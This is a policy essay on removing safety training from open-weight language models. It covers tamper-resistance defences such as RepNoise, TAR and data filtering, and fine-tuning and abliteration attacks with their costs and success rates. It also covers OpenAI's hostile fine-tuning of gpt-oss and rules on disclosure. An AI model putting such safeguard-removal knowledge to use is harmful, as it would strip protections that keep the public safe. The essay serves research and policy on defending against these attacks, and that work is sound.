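They examined two defences. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal response to harmful material resembles random noise. Its inventors reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after hostile fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. TAR, short for Tamper Attack Resistance, first suppresses a model's knowledge of weapons, then simulates attacks during training to make that knowledge hard to recover. Its inventors tested it against 28 simulated attackers and claimed it resisted up to 5,000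 steps of fine-tuning.

Qi's team, from Princeton and Google, repeated the tests with small changes. For RepNoise, they used the inventors' own protected model, code and data, but ran the attack five times with the training examples in random order, instead of the fixed order used in the original test. This change alone made both defences fail. Other small changes, such as different software for the same attack or slightly reworded prompts in the final test, also made the defences look much weaker.

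Qi and colleagues credit the developers of both defences with useful early work, and accept that the defences may still make attacks harder. But they object that broad claims of durability mislead people when the tests behind them are narrow. They compare this with the rating of safes. One common rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so the buyer knows roughly what protection to expect without being promised that the safe is unbreakable.

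Qi and colleagues note that policymakers had begun to suggest durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks of open weights. If nobody had checked the claims made for these defences, a government might have accepted one of them as grounds for allowing a release.

Later work has not restored confidence in these defences. Kuo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested TAR and a newer defence called SEAM against simple attacks that involve no retraining. The attackers' success rate rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. The researchers counted a success if any one of many versions of an attack worked, which makes these rates higher. The results still fit the pattern in *TamperBench* of defences doing much worse in independent tests.

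In one test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TAR reduced abliteration's success rate from 85% of prompts to 26%. But the protected model scored 47.4% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary version. A deployer who chose TAR for safety would have got a much less capable model that still wasn't safe from a determined attacker.

Publishing these failures probably gave attackers little, since the protected models were research prototypes that few people had reason to attack. But the corrections were possible only because the inventors had released their protected models and code, which let Qi's team repeat the original tests. A regulator can find out whether a safeguard lasts without seeing the models and code, as long as someone independent can examine them.

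### Defences that start from known failures

People who develop defences also need to know what has already failed. O'Brien and colleagues cite nine papers in which fine-tuning undid earlier defences. They suspected that this happened partly because the field focused on changing models after pretraining, when the models already have the harmful knowledge. So they tried to stop models from acquiring it.

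They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Before training, they searched the text for terms related to dangerous biology. In one version, they discarded every document that contained enough of these terms, which removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another, they also used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on tests of unrelated abilities.

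The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million fragments of text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this hostile training. The UK AI Security Institute's claim that filtering worked more than ten times as well as defences added afterwards is based on this result.

Ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, so an attacker with enough money and patience could do much more. O'Brien's team admit that anyone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands. They think good training material may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, because the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to produce. But they don't know how much an attack's success depends on the effort put into its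 training material.

Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user or a search tool put it in the prompt. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined such prompts with fine-tuning. Filtering also seems to do little against toxic language, perhaps because a model needs no specialised facts to produce it. The models were small, had no chat training and were tested only with multiple-choice and similar tests. The later paper that disputes the result raises the possibility that something other than filtering made the models resistant.

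O'Brien and colleagues also trained some models on false information about biological threats, and found no convincing evidence that this improved on filtering alone. It often raised the models' scores on the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. Russinovich's later defence uses a related idea, putting critical mistakes in an altered model's answers. The earlier failure doesn't show that his defence will fail, but anyone testing it will want to know about the earlier result. O'Brien and colleagues kept the documents they had filtered out private as a precaution, but still published the result.

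Kuo's team built a defence specifically against abliteration. During training, they repeatedly simulated the attack and adjusted the model to give fewer harmful answers after a real attack. On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, this cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the defence reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but retraining succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Adding it to TAR lowered the rates to 67% for abliteration and 43% for retraining. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that none of the defences they tested made an attacked model as safe as an unattacked one.

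So documentation has produced better defences, though not yet good ones. Kuo's team could simulate abliteration only because they knew the full procedure. That procedure has been public since 2024, so keeping quiet about it now would make little difference to anyone building a defence. A new method of safeguard removal is a harder case, because defenders can't simulate it until someone tells them about it.

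### What American officials knew in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, had to advise the government on whether to restrict open weights. Its report, published on 30 July, supported making powerful models widely available and recommended that the government monitor them rather than mandate restrictions (NTIA, 2024). Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the agency considered only the additional risks of releasing weights, not the risks of AI in general.

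Officials already knew the basic facts about safeguard removal. DailyAI's *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses ‘open’ AI models* quotes NTIA's report as saying that malicious actors can remove safeguards by fine-tuning and then distribute the modified models. The report also says that developers can't take back weights they have published. Officials had no good way, though, to judge how much the available safeguards helped. NTIA thought it might work to weaken a model's ability to produce dangerous information before its developer releases it, but admitted to "limited technical understanding" of how different safeguards compared.

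Qi's team published their durability study that December. If it had come out before the report, officials would have known that two leading attempts at such a safeguard had failed under slightly different tests. They might still have made the same recommendation, which also rested on the benefits of open weights, but they would have had less reason to hope for a technical solution.

NTIA wanted the government to collect better evidence. According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, this meant measuring how long open models take to catch up with closed ones and developing benchmarks that might justify action, including restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* now estimates the delay, and FAR.AI's study offers one possible benchmark.

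Members of Congress knew much less. On 22 April 2026, NCITE and the House Homeland Security Committee held a closed-door demonstration where members could type questions into models without guardrails. In NCITE's research, a model with guardrails had refused to plan an attack on celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary, while an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Nickel (2026) reports in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

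The organisers concealed the models' names. According to NCITE (2026), Andrew Ogles, who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, was struck that most of the tools were available off the shelf. Some of those present apparently hadn't known how easily people could get such models, and they could learn this without learning how to remove a safeguard.

The demonstration was less useful for judging how dangerous the models were. Another member, Gabe Evans, said that models without guardrails had answered questions such as how to make a nuclear bomb. That shows only compliance, one of the two numbers in FAR.AI's formula. A politician reading the answers can't tell whether the instructions would work, and a small model with little knowledge can answer as quickly and sound as confident as a large one. To decide whether to regulate a particular model, Congress would also need to know how accurate it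 is without its safeguards and how much it adds to what people can find online.

### How much detail each decision needs

These decisions need different amounts of detail, and most need fairly little.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a fine-tuned model is ready for the public | Deployer | The bare fact that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and its own test results from before and after |
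| Whether to use a modified model for legitimate work | Deployer | The class of method, and any side effects measured on that model |
| Whether to publish a model's weights or restrict publication | Developer or regulator | The cost of removal, the class of method, and an overall score for the model without safeguards |
| Whether to believe a claim of durability | Deployer or regulator | Which classes of attack independent testers tried, and how often they succeeded |
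| How to check or improve a defence | Researcher | The full procedure |

Only researchers need the full procedure. An overall score is enough for a regulator deciding about a release, if an independent tester has confirmed that the score is sound.

A general warning covers less of this than someone who favours restraint might say. It is enough for the first decision in the table, because a company that knows fine-tuning can weaken refusals can test its own model, but it isn't enough for a decision about releasing weights. NTIA already had the general warning in 2024 and still couldn't say how much any safeguard helped. A warning that applies equally to every open-weight model also gives an official no way to identify the few that might need restrictions.

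Experts could instead brief officials privately. The April demonstration shows that this can work without revealing the models' names or the method. But private briefings reach few people. NCITE (2026) describes the April session as being for the committee's 33 members, though Nickel's report says it was open to all House members. State legislatures are writing their own AI rules, other countries have their own regulators, and nobody can privately brief every business that might fine-tune a model. Secret evidence is also hard to correct. Qi's team could hardly have challenged a confidential claim about RepNoise or TAR. Confidential channels make more sense for the details of a new method, which few people need.

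The hardest objection to answer is that people may not read what researchers publish. NCITE returned to Congress on 1 September for a day of demonstrations open to more members and their staff. One visitor, Don Bacon, had not known about abliterated models, although papers on safeguard removal had been public for almost three years and abliteration had been in the news since at least the spring. Pedro Allende, the under secretary for science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security, said that a briefing or a piece of paper was no substitute for a member of Congress typing the questions and seeing the answers.

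He is probably right about members of Congress, who have little time and many subjects to follow. A company's engineers are more likely to read a model card before they fine-tune a model, so a warning there may do more good than another paper. A regulator can also require deployers to test refusals after fine-tuning, which would protect the public even from companies that never read the warning. But the regulator has to know about the problem before it can write that rule.

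## Can the risk be documented without the method?

Deployers and regulators can make most of their decisions without knowing how to remove a model's safeguards. An author could therefore publish the cost and results of removal and keep the procedure private. A few researchers did this in 2023, and OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it tested its own model.

### The Llama 2 studies of October 2023

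Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) described their work on Llama 2 in the forum post *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* and in a paper with almost the same title. According to the post, they used a budget of under $200 to produce a model that refused 3 of 783 harmful requests, compared with 618 for the original. The altered model also did slightly better than the original on two tests of general ability. One engineer did most of the work.

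The team thought someone might obtain the altered model and misuse it, or repeat their work and misuse the result. They kept the weights to themselves and took precautions against theft. To make the work harder to repeat, they withheld the dataset and the exact method. They thought describing the basic concept, the cost and the results was enough to make their point, but admitted that they might still inspire others to try.

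People could already get similar models. While the team was working, others published versions of Llama 2 trained to help with any request, most of them built from the base model. These refused slightly more often than the team's model but answered the large majority of the harmful prompts the team tried.

Gade and colleagues, an overlapping team, removed the safeguards from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and also kept the exact method private. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, were much more open about similar work that month. They altered eight models from five organisations, using 100 training examples and at most an hour of processor time. The original models complied with 0% to 25.5% of 200 harmful test questions, and the altered models complied with at least 98%.

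Yang and colleagues published the full procedure. They acknowledged a notable risk of misuse but argued that without openness, malicious people could exploit the weakness in secret while nobody worked on preventing it. They set one limit, leaving child sexual abuse out of their training data.

The teams also disagreed about whether companies should release model weights. Lermen's team wanted Meta to reconsider doing so, while Yang's team supported open releases and wanted developers to protect them better. Each team's position on weights was fairly consistent with its position on publishing methods, since expecting openness to produce fixes is a reason to publish both, and worrying that a release can't be undone is a reason to restrict both.

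Withholding the method seems to have achieved little. Yang's paper was already public when Lermen's post appeared, and a skilled reader could get a full procedure from it. Yang's team hadn't tried the largest Llama 2 model because they lacked the hardware, so Lermen's team mainly withheld how to do it cheaply at that size. Nine months later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safeguards from a Llama 3 model of the same size in 45 minutes for under $2.50. That price isn't strictly comparable with Lermen's $200, which also covered producing training data. Even so, withholding the method can't have delayed attackers for long.

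Withholding the method also seems to have done little to stop others from citing the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a proposal for regulating access to AI, cites the papers that withheld their methods alongside the one that didn't as evidence that safeguards can be removed for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI cited Yang's paper but not Lermen's when it made a similar point in 2025. Two citing works are too few to establish a pattern, but people writing about policy may well need only the result, while technical authors prefer work they can reproduce.

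### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Outside researchers usually get a model's weights only when everyone else does, but the developer can measure what an attacker would gain while there is still time to change the release. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss because, like FAR.AI, it objected to judging a model only by its released version.

OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good equipment and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. It then attacked a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model using its most effective training methods. Few real attackers could match this, so the test was probably harsher than most real attacks.

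The company first used reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to remove the model's refusals. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The company then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It left out a third danger it tracks, AI that improves itself, because it thought the model was far from being able to do this.

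One biology test required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it always refused, but the altered model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. On questions about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the altered model did worse than experts.

OpenAI compared the altered model with a non-refusing version of its own closed model, o3. On OpenAI's internal biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the others. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two performed about equally on average, and the altered model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access.

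The cybersecurity training achieved little, because the original model had never refused these tasks and extra practice hardly improved its scores. Neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but wouldn't substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the weights. The comparison somewhat overstated how much gpt-oss would add, because OpenAI didn't give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training and so underestimated what an attacker could get from those models.

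A small difference from existing models isn't always reassuring, though, because small differences add up over a series of releases, as they do over a series of papers. OpenAI warned about this and said developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

### What OpenAI published and what it shared privately

OpenAI published its assumptions about the attacker, its general approach, the scores and a list of limitations, but kept the altered weights private. It acknowledged that attackers might learn something about the procedure from the paper, but thought the benefits of transparency outweighed this risk because it shared only high-level details.

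The paper describes its method in a little more detail than "high-level" suggests. It gives the stages of training and the kinds of material used, which is more than the class of method but less than the full procedure. Reading it might save a skilled attacker some time, but they would still have to assemble the training material. OpenAI says that assembling some of this material probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

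The company also published the unflattering finding that its attempt to limit the model's knowledge of dangerous biology before release had no substantial effect. The attempt consisted partly of roughly halving several biological datasets used in pretraining, and the company tested it by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model trained without this reduction. O'Brien's team had more success with filtering, and it would be useful to know why. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that such comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed. Disclosing that amount would give an attacker almost no help.

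According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI gave three outside reviewers an early draft and non-public details of the training data and methods. The reviewers were SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. They also had an hour to question the people who devised the method.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations. In response, OpenAI added training material on debugging laboratory procedures, wrote a new test whose questions the model was unlikely to have seen, replaced an outdated virology test and tried giving the model better tools. It also reported that it had not adopted three recommendations marked as highly urgent. The public could therefore learn that experts had examined the method and where the company disagreed with them, without getting the details the experts saw.

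This is the best example so far of documenting the risk without publishing the whole method. Its main weakness is that OpenAI chose the reviewers and decided how long they had for the review.

### What other developers say about their models

Other developers have published much less. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation, including Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5. Six of the ten developers mentioned keeping unsafe material out of the training data. Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, for gpt-oss, and none of the ten mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing its copies.

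Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may have done something without reporting it. Some of these organisations had also released separate safety filters with their models. But if a developer tested its model without safeguards and did not disclose the result, its customers knew no more than if it had never run the test.

There is little sign that this changed in 2026. In July, Hadley complained about the silence of major open-weight laboratories, which would include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Mistral and Meta as well as Z.AI. GLM-5.3 came out after he wrote, but the figures for its altered version came from Anthropic, not Z.AI.

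*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard "Safety Card". The card would include a contact for safety concerns and a process for reporting flaws. Someone who publishes an altered version of a model could refer to the original card but couldn't simply copy it. They would have to document what they changed in the model's alignment and repeat the safety evaluation after any significant modification.

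This would help a business that fine-tunes a model in good faith. It would do less about people who remove refusals deliberately, many of whom already advertise that they have done so. A model card stating that the safeguards are gone would help cautious companies avoid the model, but it would also help people who want a model without safeguards find it.

A developer could tell its customers and regulators a good deal in a few lines. In this invented example, the percentages describe an imaginary model:

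"We removed this model's refusals by retraining and by abliteration. It then complied with 96% of dangerous requests and scored 61% on a test of hazardous biology, compared with 58% for the best open-weight model already available. A government institute repeated the tests."

The example gives the classes of method, a measure of compliance, a measure of knowledge and an independent check. It contains both numbers needed for FAR.AI's safety-gap measure, but a reader couldn't use it to alter a model.

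### What companies may keep from the public

Legislators and regulators have begun to decide who should see such results. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes the clearest distinction between readers. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must give the European AI Office a full report on any model with "systemic risk", and can leave out only what national security law requires it to omit. It must also publish a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk, but can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

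The code also calls for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how the signatory releases the model. A signatory that publishes the weights of such a model should therefore have to tell the Office how well its safeguards survive such attacks. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes its own duties on every provider of a model with systemic risk, even if the weights are open. OpenAI and Mistral were among the first signatories in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and none of the leading Chinese developers was on the first list.

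California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They can redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they left out and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is useful because readers at least know that something is missing.

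New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to publish a redacted safety plan and, on request, to show state officials a copy redacted only where federal law requires it. Lawmakers later amended the act to follow California's law more closely.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also drafted voluntary guidance on misuse, AI 800-1. The second draft, from January 2025, covers both open-weight and closed models. It encourages developers to be open about the risk of misuse but careful with details that could make misuse easier.

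None of the three laws and codes exempts the most powerful models just because their weights are open. But the rules apply mainly to models trained with a great deal of computing power. As Toh and Jain explain, the EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times higher. A common estimate of the computing power used in training is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × fragments of training text

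Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 32 billion active parameters (those it uses for each fragment) and was trained on 15.5 trillion fragments. That gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's. Kimi K3 is much larger and may have crossed the EU's threshold, but a capable open-weight model can stay below both.

The rules also do little about people who modify models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and abliteration uses almost none.

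Where the rules do apply, they are clearer about who may see the results of a removal test than about whether anyone has to run one. California lets developers describe their own approach to catastrophic risk and doesn't specifically require them to attack their own models, so a company might never test a model without its safeguards and would then have no results to redact.

### A cost still attracts attention

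The compromise doesn't remove the attention hazard, since the author still publishes a price. An author could give a range instead. For many decisions, a regulator only needs to know whether a hobbyist could remove a model's safeguards, or only a company or a state.

However, a vague figure is less persuasive and easier for a developer to dismiss. For familiar methods and ordinary models, there seems little reason to hide the exact figure, since attackers can already read that removal takes minutes. If a model has resisted every known method and someone then finds a way to remove its safeguards with few resources, publishing the figure alone could prompt attackers to search for the method. In that case, it makes sense to give the figure to the developer and regulators first, and to publish only that the safeguards can be removed.

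### Warnings are easier to check than reassurances

Outsiders also find it harder to check a result without the method. The Llama 2 figures are a small example. Between the post and a later version of the paper, the original model's refusals rose from 618 of the 783 requests (79%) to 744 (95%), and the altered model's rose from 3 to 5. Lermen and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. For the altered model, they later added a human reader and used whichever count was higher. A longer list of phrases might explain the change in the original model's score, but readers would need the model's answers to confirm that.

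The difference doesn't affect the main finding, because the altered model refused almost nothing either way. One success is enough to show that someone can remove a model's safeguards for $200, and another team can confirm it with its own method. Withholding the procedure therefore doesn't weaken this sort of warning much.

OpenAI's claim about gpt-oss is harder to confirm because it concerns roughly the most that an attacker could get out of the model. The company might have failed to get more only because it didn't try hard enough. OpenAI acknowledges that its training sets were small and its tools fairly simple, so a more thorough effort might have done better. To judge how much better, a reader needs to know a lot about what the company did.

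Anyone can now attack gpt-oss and publish a stronger result if they get one, because the weights are public. But that result would come too late to affect the release. So a developer that uses a worst-case test to justify publishing weights should have to show an independent reviewer more of its method than a researcher who is only warning that safeguards fail should.

General warnings also depend on detailed work by other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tells governments that users can undo an open-weight model's safety training. It gives no procedure, but it cites nine other works for its statement about the ways to do this. If every researcher had published only a cost and a conclusion, its writers would have had to take much of the evidence on trust.

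### Who should get the rest?

Researchers who need the withheld details could be given them privately, but in 2023 such sharing was rather informal. Lermen's team offered to share their test questions on request. They said in the post that they had not given the altered weights to anyone outside their research group. But when a reader suggested studying how the altered model worked internally, a team member asked whether the reader had a background in such research and offered access. In the later paper, the team says only that they didn't release the weights publicly.

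The offer was sensible, because this kind of research might help someone build a better defence. But it left one person to decide whom to trust, apparently based on a short forum exchange. An author who withholds details should settle in advance who can ask for them, what a requester must show and who will decide.

Some access gates, such as Young's, approve every request automatically. Collecting names may deter a few people, and the list might help investigators later if the names are real. But anyone who gets access can pass a copy to others who never gave their names.

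Toh and Jain want regulators to control access to the models themselves. Anyone could use the least capable models anonymously, while users of more capable ones would have to register and accept limits that tighten as capability rises. Only approved organisations could use the most capable models, and developers wouldn't publish the weights. Auditors and people who test models by attacking them would get special access to the upper two tiers. Toh and Jain concede that this wouldn't eliminate misuse.

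Their plan would make removal tests much more important. If someone can remove a model's safeguards, the model would get the narrowest access in its tier, or might move up a tier until the developer showed that it was safe. But with enough effort, people can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, so every such model would fail unless the regulator specified how much effort the test allows.

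An independent body could also decide who sees the details of removal research. Toh and Jain recommend one to assign models to tiers, and national AI institutes already have some of the necessary staff. The UK AI Security Institute ranks audits with full access to a model as one of the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks, because they let auditors measure what the model does after hostile fine-tuning. If the institute chose the auditors and ran the tests before release, companies couldn't pick sympathetic reviewers.

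Independent researchers would still need legal protection, because vetted access is of limited use if they risk a lawsuit for what they do with it. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models don't consistently promise not to sue people who test safeguards in good faith, and that some use legal terms or technical obstacles to discourage this testing.

An institute could sometimes keep an altered model's files and let approved researchers question the model on the institute's own computers. That would be enough for many tests of the model's knowledge, but researchers studying its internal workings need closer access. Casper and colleagues describe ways to let people run a model without possessing all of it, but these methods are immature. Splitting a model between the user's computer and a server is slow for language models because the two have to exchange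 data at every step. Running a model in encrypted form is practical only up to tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss has thousands of times as many.

American officials failed to find a workable way to share the redacted H5N1 details in 2012. Sharing withheld details about safeguard removal is easier in one respect, because fewer people need them. A few dozen research groups and several government institutes might be enough to check new methods and build defences.

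Any list that short will leave out capable people, including students and researchers in countries without an AI institute. They can still download the original weights and try the published methods, as an attacker can, so vetting achieves little for an ordinary abliterated model. It is more useful for a new method, or for an altered model that would be expensive to reproduce, such as the one OpenAI trained on its own collection of biological material.
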